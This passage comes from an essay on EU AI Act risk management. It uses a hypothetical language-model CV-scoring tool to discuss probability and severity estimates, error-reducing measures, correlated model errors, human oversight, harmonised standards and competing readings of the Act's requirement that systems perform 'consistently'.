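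For the recruitment tool, a third option is to estimate the probability per job search. Someone who sends 50 applications to employers that use the tool has a probability of 1 − 0.998<sup>50</sup>, or about 9.5%, of at least one wrongful rejection, assuming that failures are random and independent. If the tool consistently misjudges something in that person's CV, it may reject all 50. Run-to-run variation and a fixed fault can therefore have very different consequences for the people affected, even if the overall failure rate is the same.

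Some probabilities are also very hard to measure. Gasiola and colleagues mention the chance that a CV-scoring tool causes broader harm to society. Measuring this would require tracing the tool's effects far beyond the hiring decision. Other events are so rare that nobody has observed them, so dividing failures by trials gives a probability of zero. A provider can avoid this by using a Bayesian method, which starts with an initial estimate and updates it with the evidence. If every failure rate is considered equally plausible at the start, 100 trials without a failure give an estimate of about 1%. To be cautious, the provider could also use an upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at a stated level of confidence.

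This freedom allows "risk hacking", Gasiola and colleagues' term for choosing whichever interpretation of probability gives the most convenient result. A provider that treats unobserved failures as impossible has a reason to collect less data, because a shorter test will find fewer failures. A provider could also divide "wrongful rejection" into ten hazards by cause, so that each has a probability of only 0.02%. Gasiola and colleagues recommend estimating risk under several interpretations. For the recruitment tool, reporting the rate per application alongside the expected number of people affected each year would take almost no extra work.

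### Severity and how to combine it with probability

Severity is harder to quantify than probability. Gasiola and colleagues note that many violations of rights leave no visible trace, that the same event harms some people more than others, and that the effects can be difficult to follow. Severity also has no natural unit. In its impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money, although courts do sometimes award a sum for a violation. In *Bindl v Commission*, the EU was ordered to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country.

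Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead of pricing them. It is easier to agree that one harm is worse than another than to agree that it is exactly a hundred times worse. The trouble is that a ranking can't be multiplied by a probability, and multiplication is the most common way to combine the two. It gives the expected risk, which is the sum over all possible harmful events:

$$\text{Expected risk} = \sum_E P(E) \times s(E)$$

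Here *P(E)* is the probability of event *E* and *s(E)* its severity.

One hazard of the recruitment tool, Hazard A, is the wrongful rejection of a qualified applicant, with a severity of 10 on an invented scale. Another, Hazard B, is that the tool copies confidential details, such as the address of an applicant hiding from a violent partner, into a comment that a stranger reads. Hazard B has a severity of 1,000 on the same scale.

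| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per application | 0.002 | 0.00001 |
| Severity | 10 | 1,000 |
| Probability × severity | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Expected cases a year | 200 | 1 |
| Probability of at least one case a year | almost 100% | 63% |

Multiplication ranks hazard A first, with twice the expected risk of hazard B. The ranking would reverse if the provider had set hazard B's severity above 2,000, and nobody can measure severity that precisely. The ranking also depends on which event's probability the provider uses. Multiplying severity by the probability of at least one case a year gives about 10 for hazard A and about 632 for hazard B, because this calculation counts hazard A's 200 wrongful rejections as one.

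A severity-first approach ranks hazard B first whichever event the provider chooses. The assessor checks severity against a threshold and only then considers probability. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this fits the Act better than expected risk, which can overlook extreme but very unlikely harms. They point to Article 5, which bans some practices because of their severity, without any calculation of probability. These include most real-time facial recognition by police in public places. Annex III likewise lists uses that could do serious harm, and Article 6(3) then exempts systems that pose no significant risk in practice.

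These examples concern how the Act classifies whole systems. They are weaker evidence of how a provider should rank hazards within one system, since neither Article 3(2) nor Article 9 prescribes an order. A strict severity threshold would also be dangerous within one system. A provider that examined only hazards with a severity above 100 would never estimate how many qualified applicants the tool rejects, although point (a) requires it to analyse every known risk. Ranking hazards by severity is more useful for deciding which ones to investigate first and most thoroughly.

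Gasiola and colleagues combine it with a balancing analysis, which also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the risk, and what regulation would cost providers, deployers and authorities. This may explain the legislators' choices well, but it gives a provider even more quantities to estimate. According to their paper, neither the Act's impact assessment nor the Commission's guidelines up to 2025 set out a specific method of calculation.

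### Treating violations of rights as risks

Karen Yeung, a legal scholar who served on the Commission's expert group on AI ethics, doubts that this approach can protect fundamental rights. She sets out her objections in a chapter with Nathalie Smuha (Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*), in a section on enforcement that is mainly hers. Regulators have long experience of risks to health and safety, but the systems in Annex III are more likely to interfere with rights. The Act does not explain what a "risk to fundamental rights" is or how to assess one. Even a software company that could assess such a risk would still have to judge how much of it is acceptable. For most Annex III systems, no independent body checks that judgement before the system goes into use.

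A deeper objection is that treating 99.8% of applicants properly makes no difference to the claim of a woman whom the tool rejects because of her ethnic origin. A post by the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) describes the Act's language of acceptable residual risk (the risk that remains after measures to reduce it) as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

Assessing a risk to a right does not make the right negotiable. A provider that estimates how often its tool discriminates is still not permitted to discriminate, but it needs the estimate to tell whether a new version discriminates less than the old one. Gasiola and colleagues add that courts already assess how serious an interference with a right is when they decide whether it is proportionate. They also argue that unless the law distinguishes between greater and smaller risks, it must regulate every AI system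 in the same way.

Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, rejects a pure comparison of risks and benefits that gives rights and economic interests equal standing. He argues that a high risk of prejudice to fundamental rights cannot be acceptable unless the Act provides a specific exception. On this view, probability can help a provider decide which risks to address first, but a product's profitability does not justify a serious risk of discrimination.

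Article 9 operates alongside other safeguards, including discrimination and data protection law. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* (Gill-Pedro, 2025) argues that this duty is a minimum, so national authorities may demand more rigorous assessments from public bodies, whereas the provider's duties are fully harmonised across the EU. But Article 27 helps few applicants in the running example, because most private employers do not have to carry out such an assessment.

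These replies largely answer the objection that risks to rights can't be assessed, but do much less to answer Yeung's question about who should assess them. Gasiola and colleagues defend quantification but share some of her concern. They warn that leaving the method to providers and deployers invites risk hacking.

One remedy is to involve the people at risk. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) describes a guide to Article 27 assessments from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. The guide recommends that deployers discuss severity and likelihood with potentially affected people or their representatives, and with experts in fundamental rights. Job applicants could probably tell the maker of the recruitment tool a good deal about how much harm a wrongful rejection does, but Article 9 does not require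 the company to ask them.

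## Reducing risks and deciding what remains acceptable

Article 9(5) of the AI Act requires the provider to reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". This applies to each hazard separately and to the system as a whole. The European Commission's current text lists three kinds of measures:

- (a) Eliminate or reduce the risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
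- (b) Where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
- (c) Give deployers the information required by Article 13 and, where appropriate, training.

The order matters, as it does in conventional product safety. An engineer first tries to remove the gap where a lift door could trap a hand, then adds a sensor, and uses a warning sign only for the remaining danger. Similarly, the provider of the recruitment tool can't just warn in the manual that scores may vary if it could have reduced the variation. A warning works only if the recruiter reads it, remembers it and knows how to respond. The provider must also consider the knowledge and training it can expect deployers to have, and a small employer may have nobody who understands standard deviations.

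The duty to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" sounds very strict because it does not mention cost. It does not clearly require deterministic inference, even where this is feasible because a company runs its own model, since making a wrong score reproducible does not make it less harmful. Article 9(3) covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce, and Article 9(4) refers to "an appropriate balance" in implementing the measures, so there is also some room to consider cost, though it is unclear how much.

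### Design: narrower use and steadier scores

Giving the model a smaller task is often the most effective design change. The recruitment tool could list which of the job's requirements each CV meets and quote the relevant lines, instead of scoring applicants from 0 to 100. A recruiter can check a quoted line against the CV in seconds but has nothing to check a score of 71 against. The provider could also make the software reject CVs in untested languages. If the provider only asks employers not to upload them, it is relying on information under point (c) rather than on design.

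Another option is to keep the score and make it less random. The provider could lower the temperature, though this might reduce accuracy, or run the tool several times and average the results. Suppose an employer rejects everyone who scores below 65, and one applicant's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5. On a single run, this applicant would score below 65 about 16% of the time. Averaging four independent runs halves the standard deviation.

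Averaging does not help an applicant whom the model consistently underrates. Suppose another applicant also deserves 70, but the tool's scores vary around 62:

| Runs averaged | Chance of rejecting the applicant scored around 70 | Chance of accepting the applicant scored around 62 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 3.6% |

The second applicant was better off with the noisy tool because it sometimes let them through. A provider should therefore look for consistent errors before averaging outputs, because averaging makes the effects of those errors more certain.

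Showing broad bands such as "strong", "possible" and "weak" has a similar weakness. This hides the difference between scores of 64 and 71 if both fall in the same band, but an applicant near a boundary can move a whole band from one run to the next.

### Mitigation: checks, refusals and a fallback

Ordinary software can easily catch some errors. A rule-based check can confirm that the employment dates in the tool's summary also appear in the CV, or block any comment that contains a postal address, but nobody can write a rule for whether someone would be good at a job. In the earlier example, the tool disclosed an applicant's confidential details about once a year. A filter that caught 90% of these cases would reduce that to about once in ten years. Such a filter always gives the same result for the same text, so conventional testing works well on it.

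The tool could also withhold a score when its output seems uncertain. For example, it could score each CV three times and pass the application to a recruiter if the highest and lowest scores are too far apart. With a standard deviation of 5, the highest and lowest of three independent scores differ by more than 5 points about 76% of the time, so a limit of 5 would make the tool nearly useless. A limit of 15 would refer about 9% of applications. The check is worthwhile only if scores vary more for CVs that are difficult for the tool to score. If scores vary equally for all CVs, chance alone determines which applications are referred. The check also cannot detect errors that the tool makes consistently.

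Refusals can also be unfair. If the tool refuses to score 9% of all applications but 40% of those from people with foreign degrees, these applicants may wait longer for an answer. The provider should count refusals by group, just as it counts errors.

When a system refuses to give an output, the case must be handled another way. For the recruitment tool, a conventional fallback might be a fixed checklist, or a recruiter who reads the application without a score. If the tool refuses 9% of 100,000 applications a year, recruiters have 9,000 to read, which takes 750 hours at five minutes each. If employers don't have the staff, recruiters will probably rush through these applications or leave them unread.

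### Running the system several times

Redundancy means using several components for the same job, so that the system still works if one of them fails. Suppose the tool has to decide whether an applicant holds a required licence, and gets this wrong 5% of the time. The provider runs it three times and takes the majority answer, which is wrong if at least two runs are wrong. If *p* is the error rate of one run and the runs are independent, the error rate of the vote is:

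$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725$$

If a tool misreads 5% of CVs, running it three times on each CV and taking the majority result reduces the error rate to about 0.7%, provided the errors in each run are independent. If the tool misreads the same CVs every time, the rate stays at 5%.

Some errors are likely to be random and others to recur on every run. In each row of the following table, a single run is wrong 5% of the time. The rows differ in how many applications the tool always gets wrong. The remaining errors are random and independent.

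| Applications the tool always gets wrong | Error rate of the majority vote | Errors in 100,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.7% | 725 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 1,472 |
| 2.5% | 2.7% | 2,689 |
| 4% | 4.0% | 4,031 |
| 5% | 5.0% | 5,000 |

Voting cannot bring the error rate below the share of applications that the tool always gets wrong. The provider can estimate that share by running a set of CVs with known answers ten times each and counting those it gets wrong nearly every time. This test takes little effort, and a provider should run it before claiming that voting helps.

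### Do different models make different mistakes?

Models from different companies have often been trained on similar text and share many of their mistakes, so using three different models instead of one may not solve the problem.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

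Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well CVs matched job descriptions, a task very close to the recruitment tool's. They compared the ratings with human ratings for 450 pairs of CVs and jobs. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, their deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how many errors the models share, because if a human rater was too generous to one CV, every model would seem to have underrated it.

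More recent tests also found shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors may explain this gap, but so may the voting method, since a simple vote gives the weakest models as much weight as the best one. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a provider would not know which model to believe. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test in which four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all failed the same 6 of 46 questions. The sample is too small to prove much, but the models gave their shared wrong answers with high confidence.

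Instead of holding a vote, a provider might use a second model to check the first. The danger then is that both accept the same false statement, for example that an applicant has no driving licence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often this happens:

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

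Here *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which each model accepts false statements, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If both rates are 5% and the errors are uncorrelated, both models are wrong 0.25% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong almost 1.7% of the time, nearly seven times as often.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 downloadable models from five model families on true and false claims. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families rather than the same one reduced the correlation between the paired models from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. For a provider choosing a checker, accuracy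 is usually a better guide than whether the checker comes from a different company. Adding more checkers may not help much either. The paper cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

The same paper suggests a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The provider asks both models whether an applicant has at least five years' experience, and separately whether the applicant has less than five. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, since one of the answers must be wrong. This is easy to add to the recruitment tool as a rule-based check. It misses cases where both models get both answers the wrong way round, because those answers are consistent with each other.

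Shared errors also matter to people who apply to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each employer interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many were treated unfairly. But it suggests that an applicant whom one tool underrates can't count on the next employer's tool to correct the mistake.

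### Human oversight

Human review is the safeguard that providers of tools like this one are most likely to fall back on. Article 14 requires them to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They can build the necessary features into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the overseers must be able to do, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

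- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system, so that it halts in a safe state.

The safe state is simple for the recruitment tool, because recruiters can go back to an unscored list. It is harder for an AI agent. If someone stops an agent halfway through sending 500 rejection letters, only 250 people will have received a decision. A better design would have the agent prepare all the letters and wait for a recruiter's approval before sending any.

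Automation bias is much older than language models and is a familiar problem in aviation. The Act requires the provider to enable people to remain aware of it, but awareness may not be enough if a recruiter has 300 applications to read in a morning. The provider designs the screen, while the employer decides how much time the recruiter gets, so neither controls all the causes of the bias. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, warns that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea". He adds that people do not always judge an AI's decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how the system reached them.

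That is an expert's opinion rather than an experimental result, but a simple calculation shows why he may be right. Suppose the tool makes 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 applications, an error rate of 1%. Recruiters review every application and correct half of these mistakes, leaving 500. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 99,000 correct results, they add 990 mistakes, bringing the total to 1,490, which is more than before the review. To reduce the number of mistakes, they would have to wrongly change fewer than about 0.5% of the correct results, and this limit gets lower as the tool's mistakes become rarer.

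A provider that counts on human review to reduce a risk should therefore test the tool and its reviewers together. It could give recruiters applications with known errors and record how many errors they catch and how many correct results they wrongly change. Errors should be about as rare as in real use, since recruiters who find a mistake in every fifth application will probably be more alert than those who find one in every hundred. Such a test needs many applications, which makes it expensive.

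For remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a public place, the Act requires two competent people to verify a match separately before the deployer acts on it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The second check is another form of redundancy, and its value also depends on independence. A second person who knows that the first has confirmed the match is more likely to repeat the same mistake.

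### What a reviewer can't see in one output

A recruiter who sees a score of 64 can compare it with the CV and decide that it is too low. The recruiter can't tell from this one number whether the tool would usually give 64 or whether the next run would give 71. Under Article 14, overseers are expected to notice anomalies, but they can't identify an unlucky score from a single run.

This is especially misleading when recruiters compare applicants. Suppose the tool rates two people equally on average, and each person's scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 5. In about a third of such comparisons, the recruiter will see a gap of 7 points or more. The gap looks like a difference between the applicants, and the recruiter cannot tell from the two scores that it is random.

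The provider can help by showing the range of scores from several runs, for instance "62 to 73", and by marking applicants whose range includes the employer's cut-off. But a narrow range can create false confidence, because a tool that misreads a CV in the same way each time will produce very similar scores. To spot this mistake, the recruiter needs to see the evidence the tool used, such as the qualifications it found in the CV. It also helps if recruiters judge some applications before they see the score, so that it doesn't influence their judgement.

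Recruiters may never see the most harmful outputs, because they tend to read applications from the top of the list and wrongly rejected applicants are near the bottom. Random checks would find few of these applicants. If 80,000 applications fall below the cut-off and 400 are there by mistake, a recruiter has to read 200 rejected applications on average to find one mistake. Checking applications just below the cut-off would probably find more of the random errors, but it could miss applicants whom the tool badly underrates.

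### Who decides that the remaining risk is acceptable

Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the residual risk is acceptable, but in practice the provider does. For nearly all Annex III systems, no outside body reviews that judgement before the system goes into use. An authority can disagree later, but by then the system may have processed many thousands of applications.

The draft CEN-CENELEC standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, takes the same approach. According to its introduction, the provider reduces the risks and evaluates whether the residual risks are acceptable. The draft defines an acceptable risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". It takes this definition from general product safety, where a company can often look at decades of accidents, court cases and public debate. The maker of a recruitment tool has much less to consult,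 and there is no settled view in society on how many qualified applicants a computer may wrongly reject.

The structure of the draft shows where this judgement comes in:

1. The provider establishes a policy and criteria for acceptable risk, with separate processes for residual risk and for overall residual risk.
2. It analyses the risks and evaluates them.
3. It controls the risks according to a hierarchy of measures and verifies those measures.
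4. It evaluates the residual risk that is left and then the overall residual risk.
5. It reviews the risk management and continues to collect information after the system is on the market.

Testing has its own chapter in the draft, between those on evaluation and control. The records and other documents from the whole process form the risk management file, a term borrowed from the medical device standard ISO 14971. The file should show an authority which criteria the provider chose and whether the provider kept to them.

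The overall evaluation matters because small risks can add up. Suppose the recruitment tool has 20 hazards, and the provider accepts a 0.1% probability of harm from each. If the hazards are independent, the chance that at least one of them harms a given applicant is 1 − 0.999<sup>20</sup>, or about 2%, which the provider might not accept. The overall evaluation also makes it harder to disguise a large risk by dividing it into smaller ones.

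The criteria must be objective, but the provider chooses the limits. For the recruitment tool, an objective criterion might be that the tool causes at most one in 1,000 applicants to be wrongly rejected, overall and in each group the provider examines. "The scores are sufficiently reliable" would not be objective, because two assessors could disagree about the same results. But a limit of one in ten would be just as objective, so requiring objectivity does not stop a provider from choosing a limit that is too lax to protect applicants.

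The draft makes it harder to dismiss small effects on fundamental rights because it counts any interference with such a right as harm, even if the person suffers no tangible loss and never finds out. An annex covers criteria for such interferences, and the definitions distinguish absolute rights, which nobody may limit, from qualified rights, which the law allows others to limit under certain conditions. The draft also describes consultation as useful for taking different views into account when a provider sets its criteria. Consultation could give job applicants or their representatives a say, but the draft does not require it.

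### Should providers choose their own limits?

A single figure would not suit the standard because it covers AI systems of every kind. A failure rate that people might tolerate in a tool for sorting CVs could be disastrous in a device that controls insulin doses. Technology also changes quickly, so a limit that was demanding when the committee wrote it could soon be too easy to meet, and providers that already met it would have little reason to improve.

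To keep up with such changes, the draft requires providers to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art. It defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include research that is still experimental. A provider could argue that deterministic inference does not yet qualify, since vLLM still describes its deterministic mode as a beta. That argument will weaken as the technology matures, even if the standard does not change.

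The main objection to letting the provider decide which risks are acceptable is its conflict of interest. The provider pays for extra testing and safeguards, while job applicants suffer most of the harm if it does too little. It may also be tempted to set its limit after seeing the test results. Two providers could sell very similar recruitment tools, one accepting a wrongful rejection rate of 0.1% and the other 1%. Both could say they had followed the process, and applicants would have no way of knowing which tool was used on them.

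The same problem arises under the European Commission's own criteria for reviewing standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission explained that a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and that its tests should be reproducible. A standard that lets providers decide what risk is acceptable seems to fail the first criterion unless it places real constraints on how they decide. The second is easier to meet, even for a non-deterministic system, if reproducibility means that a second test should find a similar failure rate rather than identical outputs.

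AI systems have different uses, which is a convincing reason not to set one risk limit for all of them, but it does not explain why two tools for the same use should have different limits. Public authorities could set one limit for recruitment tools and another for exam scoring, though they would first need reliable data on how often such systems fail and how often people fail at the same task. Until they have that data, the most practical step would be to require providers to publish their criteria for acceptable risk. Employers could then compare tools before buying one, and researchers could check whether the tools met their providers' own limits.

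### Public control over the standard

Critics also object to how Europe writes the standard. In a Euronews (2025) report, Bram Vranken of the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory called the decision to delegate AI policymaking to a private body "deeply problematic". He pointed out that standards were being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. An engineering committee has expertise in measuring failure rates, but much less claim to decide how many wrongful rejections society should accept. If the standard leaves the acceptable levels open, the provider makes that decision instead of the committee.

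Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that a few large companies dominated work on the standards and that the public should know whom the experts represent. The European Commission replied that it is reasonable for companies to have a central role because the work requires technical and industry expertise and companies are the main users of the standards. It also cited a March 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. An organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the risk management standard.

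Outsiders can't easily check these claims. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert, but not the expert's employer or clients. The European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, notes that the EU's Court of Justice has recognised an overriding public interest in access to finished harmonised standards. The court has not decided whether this interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. The Commission thinks it does not, because a standard has no legal effect until it is finished and the Commission cites it. That is a reasonable reading of the law, but by then the committee has already made most of the important choices. Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry, but they may have to pay to read it. In Germany, the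 CEN-CENELEC draft on risk management costs at least €173.40.

The Ombudswoman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She encouraged more transparency from those bodies and made a series of suggestions to the Commission.

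These suggestions do not oblige the standards bodies to publish anything. If the bodies published their minutes and the experts' affiliations, the public could see who had argued for letting providers decide what risk is acceptable, and why. People would still not learn what failure rate the maker of a particular recruitment tool had accepted, because each company sets that figure itself.

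## What the law means by accuracy, robustness and consistent performance

Besides deciding how much risk is acceptable, a provider must meet the performance requirements in Article 15(1) of the AI Act. The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems must each be at an "appropriate" level, and the systems must also "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*).

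The meaning of "consistently" in Article 15(1) matters a great deal to the maker of the recruitment tool, which gave one CV 71 points and then 64. If the same CV must always get the same score, the company can hardly use a hosted model. The two scores might not breach the article if "consistently" means that the tool must be as accurate next year as it is today.

### Defined and undefined words

Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness, and paragraph 3 requires providers to declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use. For robustness, paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, particularly those that result from interaction with people or other systems. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also address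 feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The European Commission's *Article 15* page treats deliberate attacks, such as tampering with training data, under cybersecurity.

Article 9(6) also uses the word "consistently", but in a different phrase. Under the European Commission's current text, testing must ensure that high-risk systems "perform consistently for their intended purpose".

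The Act defines "performance" as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and it also defines "intended purpose". It does not define accuracy, robustness or consistency. For accuracy, Gardhouse and colleagues use guidelines that the Commission's expert group on AI published in 2019, which describe it as the ability to make correct judgements, such as putting information into the proper category, or correct predictions, recommendations and decisions. They found no definition of consistency in the Act or in prevailing technical standards, so they used the Cambridge Dictionary's, which refers to always behaving "in a similar way" and so does not require identical behaviour.

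Recital 75 clarifies robustness a little, although a recital only explains a law's purpose and creates no duties by itself. It calls for resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable" behaviour that results from limitations in the system or its environment, such as unexpected situations. *Lost in Vagueness*, a 2025 paper on robustness standards, nevertheless concludes that the definition of robustness and related provisions remain insufficiently specified.

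The Act also does not set a numerical threshold for an "appropriate" level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) notes that Article 8 requires providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions that developers of recruitment tools must answer, including what the threshold for an appropriate level of accuracy is.

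Legislators kept the phrase about performing consistently from the Commission's original proposal, which *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes, but they changed the sentence on robustness. The proposal required systems to be "resilient" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whereas the final Act requires them to be "as resilient as possible". The new wording implies that some inconsistencies will remain, although "possible" is still a demanding standard.

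### Three readings of "consistently"

The requirement to perform consistently could mean any of the following:

- **Same output:** the system gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
- **Stable average:** the system's overall accuracy and robustness stay at the same level throughout its life.
- **Even performance:** the system works about equally well for different people and under different conditions.

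The same-output reading is close to what many people would expect of a machine. Article 15(4) gives it some support by mentioning inconsistencies "within the system", since two different scores for one CV are an inconsistency in the ordinary sense. The reading also makes practical sense, because if an applicant can get a different result by submitting the same CV again, neither the applicant nor the recruiter has much reason to trust the first one. *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), which translates the Act into tests for language models, comes nearest to this reading. It derives a requirement called "Robustness and Predictability" from Article 15 and checks it with benchmarks that include consistency tests.

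On a strict version of this reading, even a change in wording would be forbidden. The recruitment tool would breach the Act if it described the same applicant as "strong" on one run and "very good" on the next. A milder version would forbid only differences that change the result, such as a score that falls below the employer's cut-off on one run but not another.

The phrase "in those respects" counts against the strict reading. It refers to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which are properties of a whole system, and a system can be equally accurate on two runs without producing the same text. The Act also lets providers test against probabilistic thresholds, which would be of little use if a single deviating output were a breach. In 2026, legislators gave generative AI its own code for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. They would have had little reason to do so if they thought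 the Act already excluded nearly every hosted language model from high-risk uses.

The stable-average reading fits Article 15(1) best, because "throughout their lifecycle" refers to time. It also suits a law whose main check takes place before sale, since that check protects people only if the system keeps performing as it did in the test. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, conclude that robustness and cybersecurity require resilience against disruptions to performance. Gardhouse and colleagues, citing this work, explain that assessors usually measure consistency by how much accuracy or robustness varies over time.

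Other technical readings of the Act take a similar approach. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets Article 15 as requiring consistent performance throughout the lifecycle. Its methods include stress tests and drift detection, which monitors whether the incoming data have changed and how the system handles the change. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes questions about how often the developer checks consistency and how the limits of those checks affect accuracy.

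On this reading, the maker of the recruitment tool would breach Article 15(1) if a supplier's update reduced the tool's accuracy from 90% in March to 80% in June. It would not breach Article 15(1) merely because the tool gave the same CV a score of 71 and then 64, or because the tool had been equally unfair to the same people since its launch.

Reading consistency as even performance would help those people most. A steady average can hide a high error rate among applicants with two surnames, and a tool meant to assess everyone who applies does not achieve its purpose for them. Article 9(6) supports this argument because it links consistency to the intended purpose. The Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights also supports it, because those rights belong to individuals.

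But neither Article 15(1) nor Article 9(6) mentions groups of people, while Article 10 has specific rules on bias in data. Discrimination law also applies to recruitment. No system performs exactly equally well for every group, so someone would also have to decide which groups to compare and how large a gap to allow.

### Two tools with the same accuracy

Suppose two versions of the recruitment tool decide whether applicants meet a job's requirements. For simplicity, assume all 100,000 applicants do, so every mistake is a wrongful rejection. Both versions are right 90% of the time.

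The fixed tool always rejects the same 10,000 people. The random tool has a 10% chance of rejecting each applicant on each run, independently of the others, so it also rejects about 10,000 people, but a different group each time.

An ordinary accuracy test cannot tell the tools apart. The difference shows up if the provider runs every application twice. The fixed tool gives the same answer both times. The random tool gives two different answers for 18% of the applications, because it can be right and then wrong, or wrong and then right:

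$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

If 90% is an appropriate level of accuracy for this job, and both tools maintain it over time, the three readings lead to these results:

| Reading | Fixed tool | Random tool |
|---|---|---|
| Same output | Complies | Fails |
| Stable average | Complies | Complies |
| Even performance | Fails if the errors are concentrated in one group | Complies |

The fixed tool could discriminate. Suppose the 10,000 people it rejects are exactly those with foreign degrees. Its accuracy is then 0% for them and 100% for everyone else. People with foreign degrees are more likely to belong to ethnic minorities, so this could well be indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without sufficient justification. If the tool instead rejects everyone who used a certain CV template, just as many people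 lose out, but discrimination law probably won't help them.

The random tool treats all groups alike, but its decisions are arbitrary. Two people with identical CVs can get opposite results, and nothing about the rejected person explains why. A private employer may generally turn someone down for a poor reason, provided it is not discriminatory. A public authority usually has to justify its decisions, and it would struggle to justify one that might have been reversed by running the tool again.

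The random tool's maker could satisfy the same-output reading by storing the first result for each application and returning it whenever the same application came in again. The tool would still wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and luck would still determine which ones. The only difference for them is that they could no longer get the right answer by resubmitting the same application.

This is a strong reason not to equate consistency with identical outputs. The stable-average reading has the best support in Article 15(1), but both tools would pass under it, so applicants would have to rely on other parts of the Act. Articles 9 and 10 require the fixed tool's maker to look for discrimination. Article 15(4) requires the random tool to be as resilient as possible to inconsistencies, which gives its maker a reason to reduce the variation where it can. An authority could also conclude that 90%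 is too low for either tool.

The acceptable amount of variation should also depend on the system's intended purpose. A recruiter may welcome different suggestions each time a tool proposes interview questions, but if the tool decides who gets an interview, a different answer on the second run undermines the purpose of using it. Courts are unlikely to settle the meaning of "consistently" before the duties apply in December 2027, so a careful provider would measure overall accuracy over time and differences between groups and between runs.

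### Do these concepts fit AI agents?

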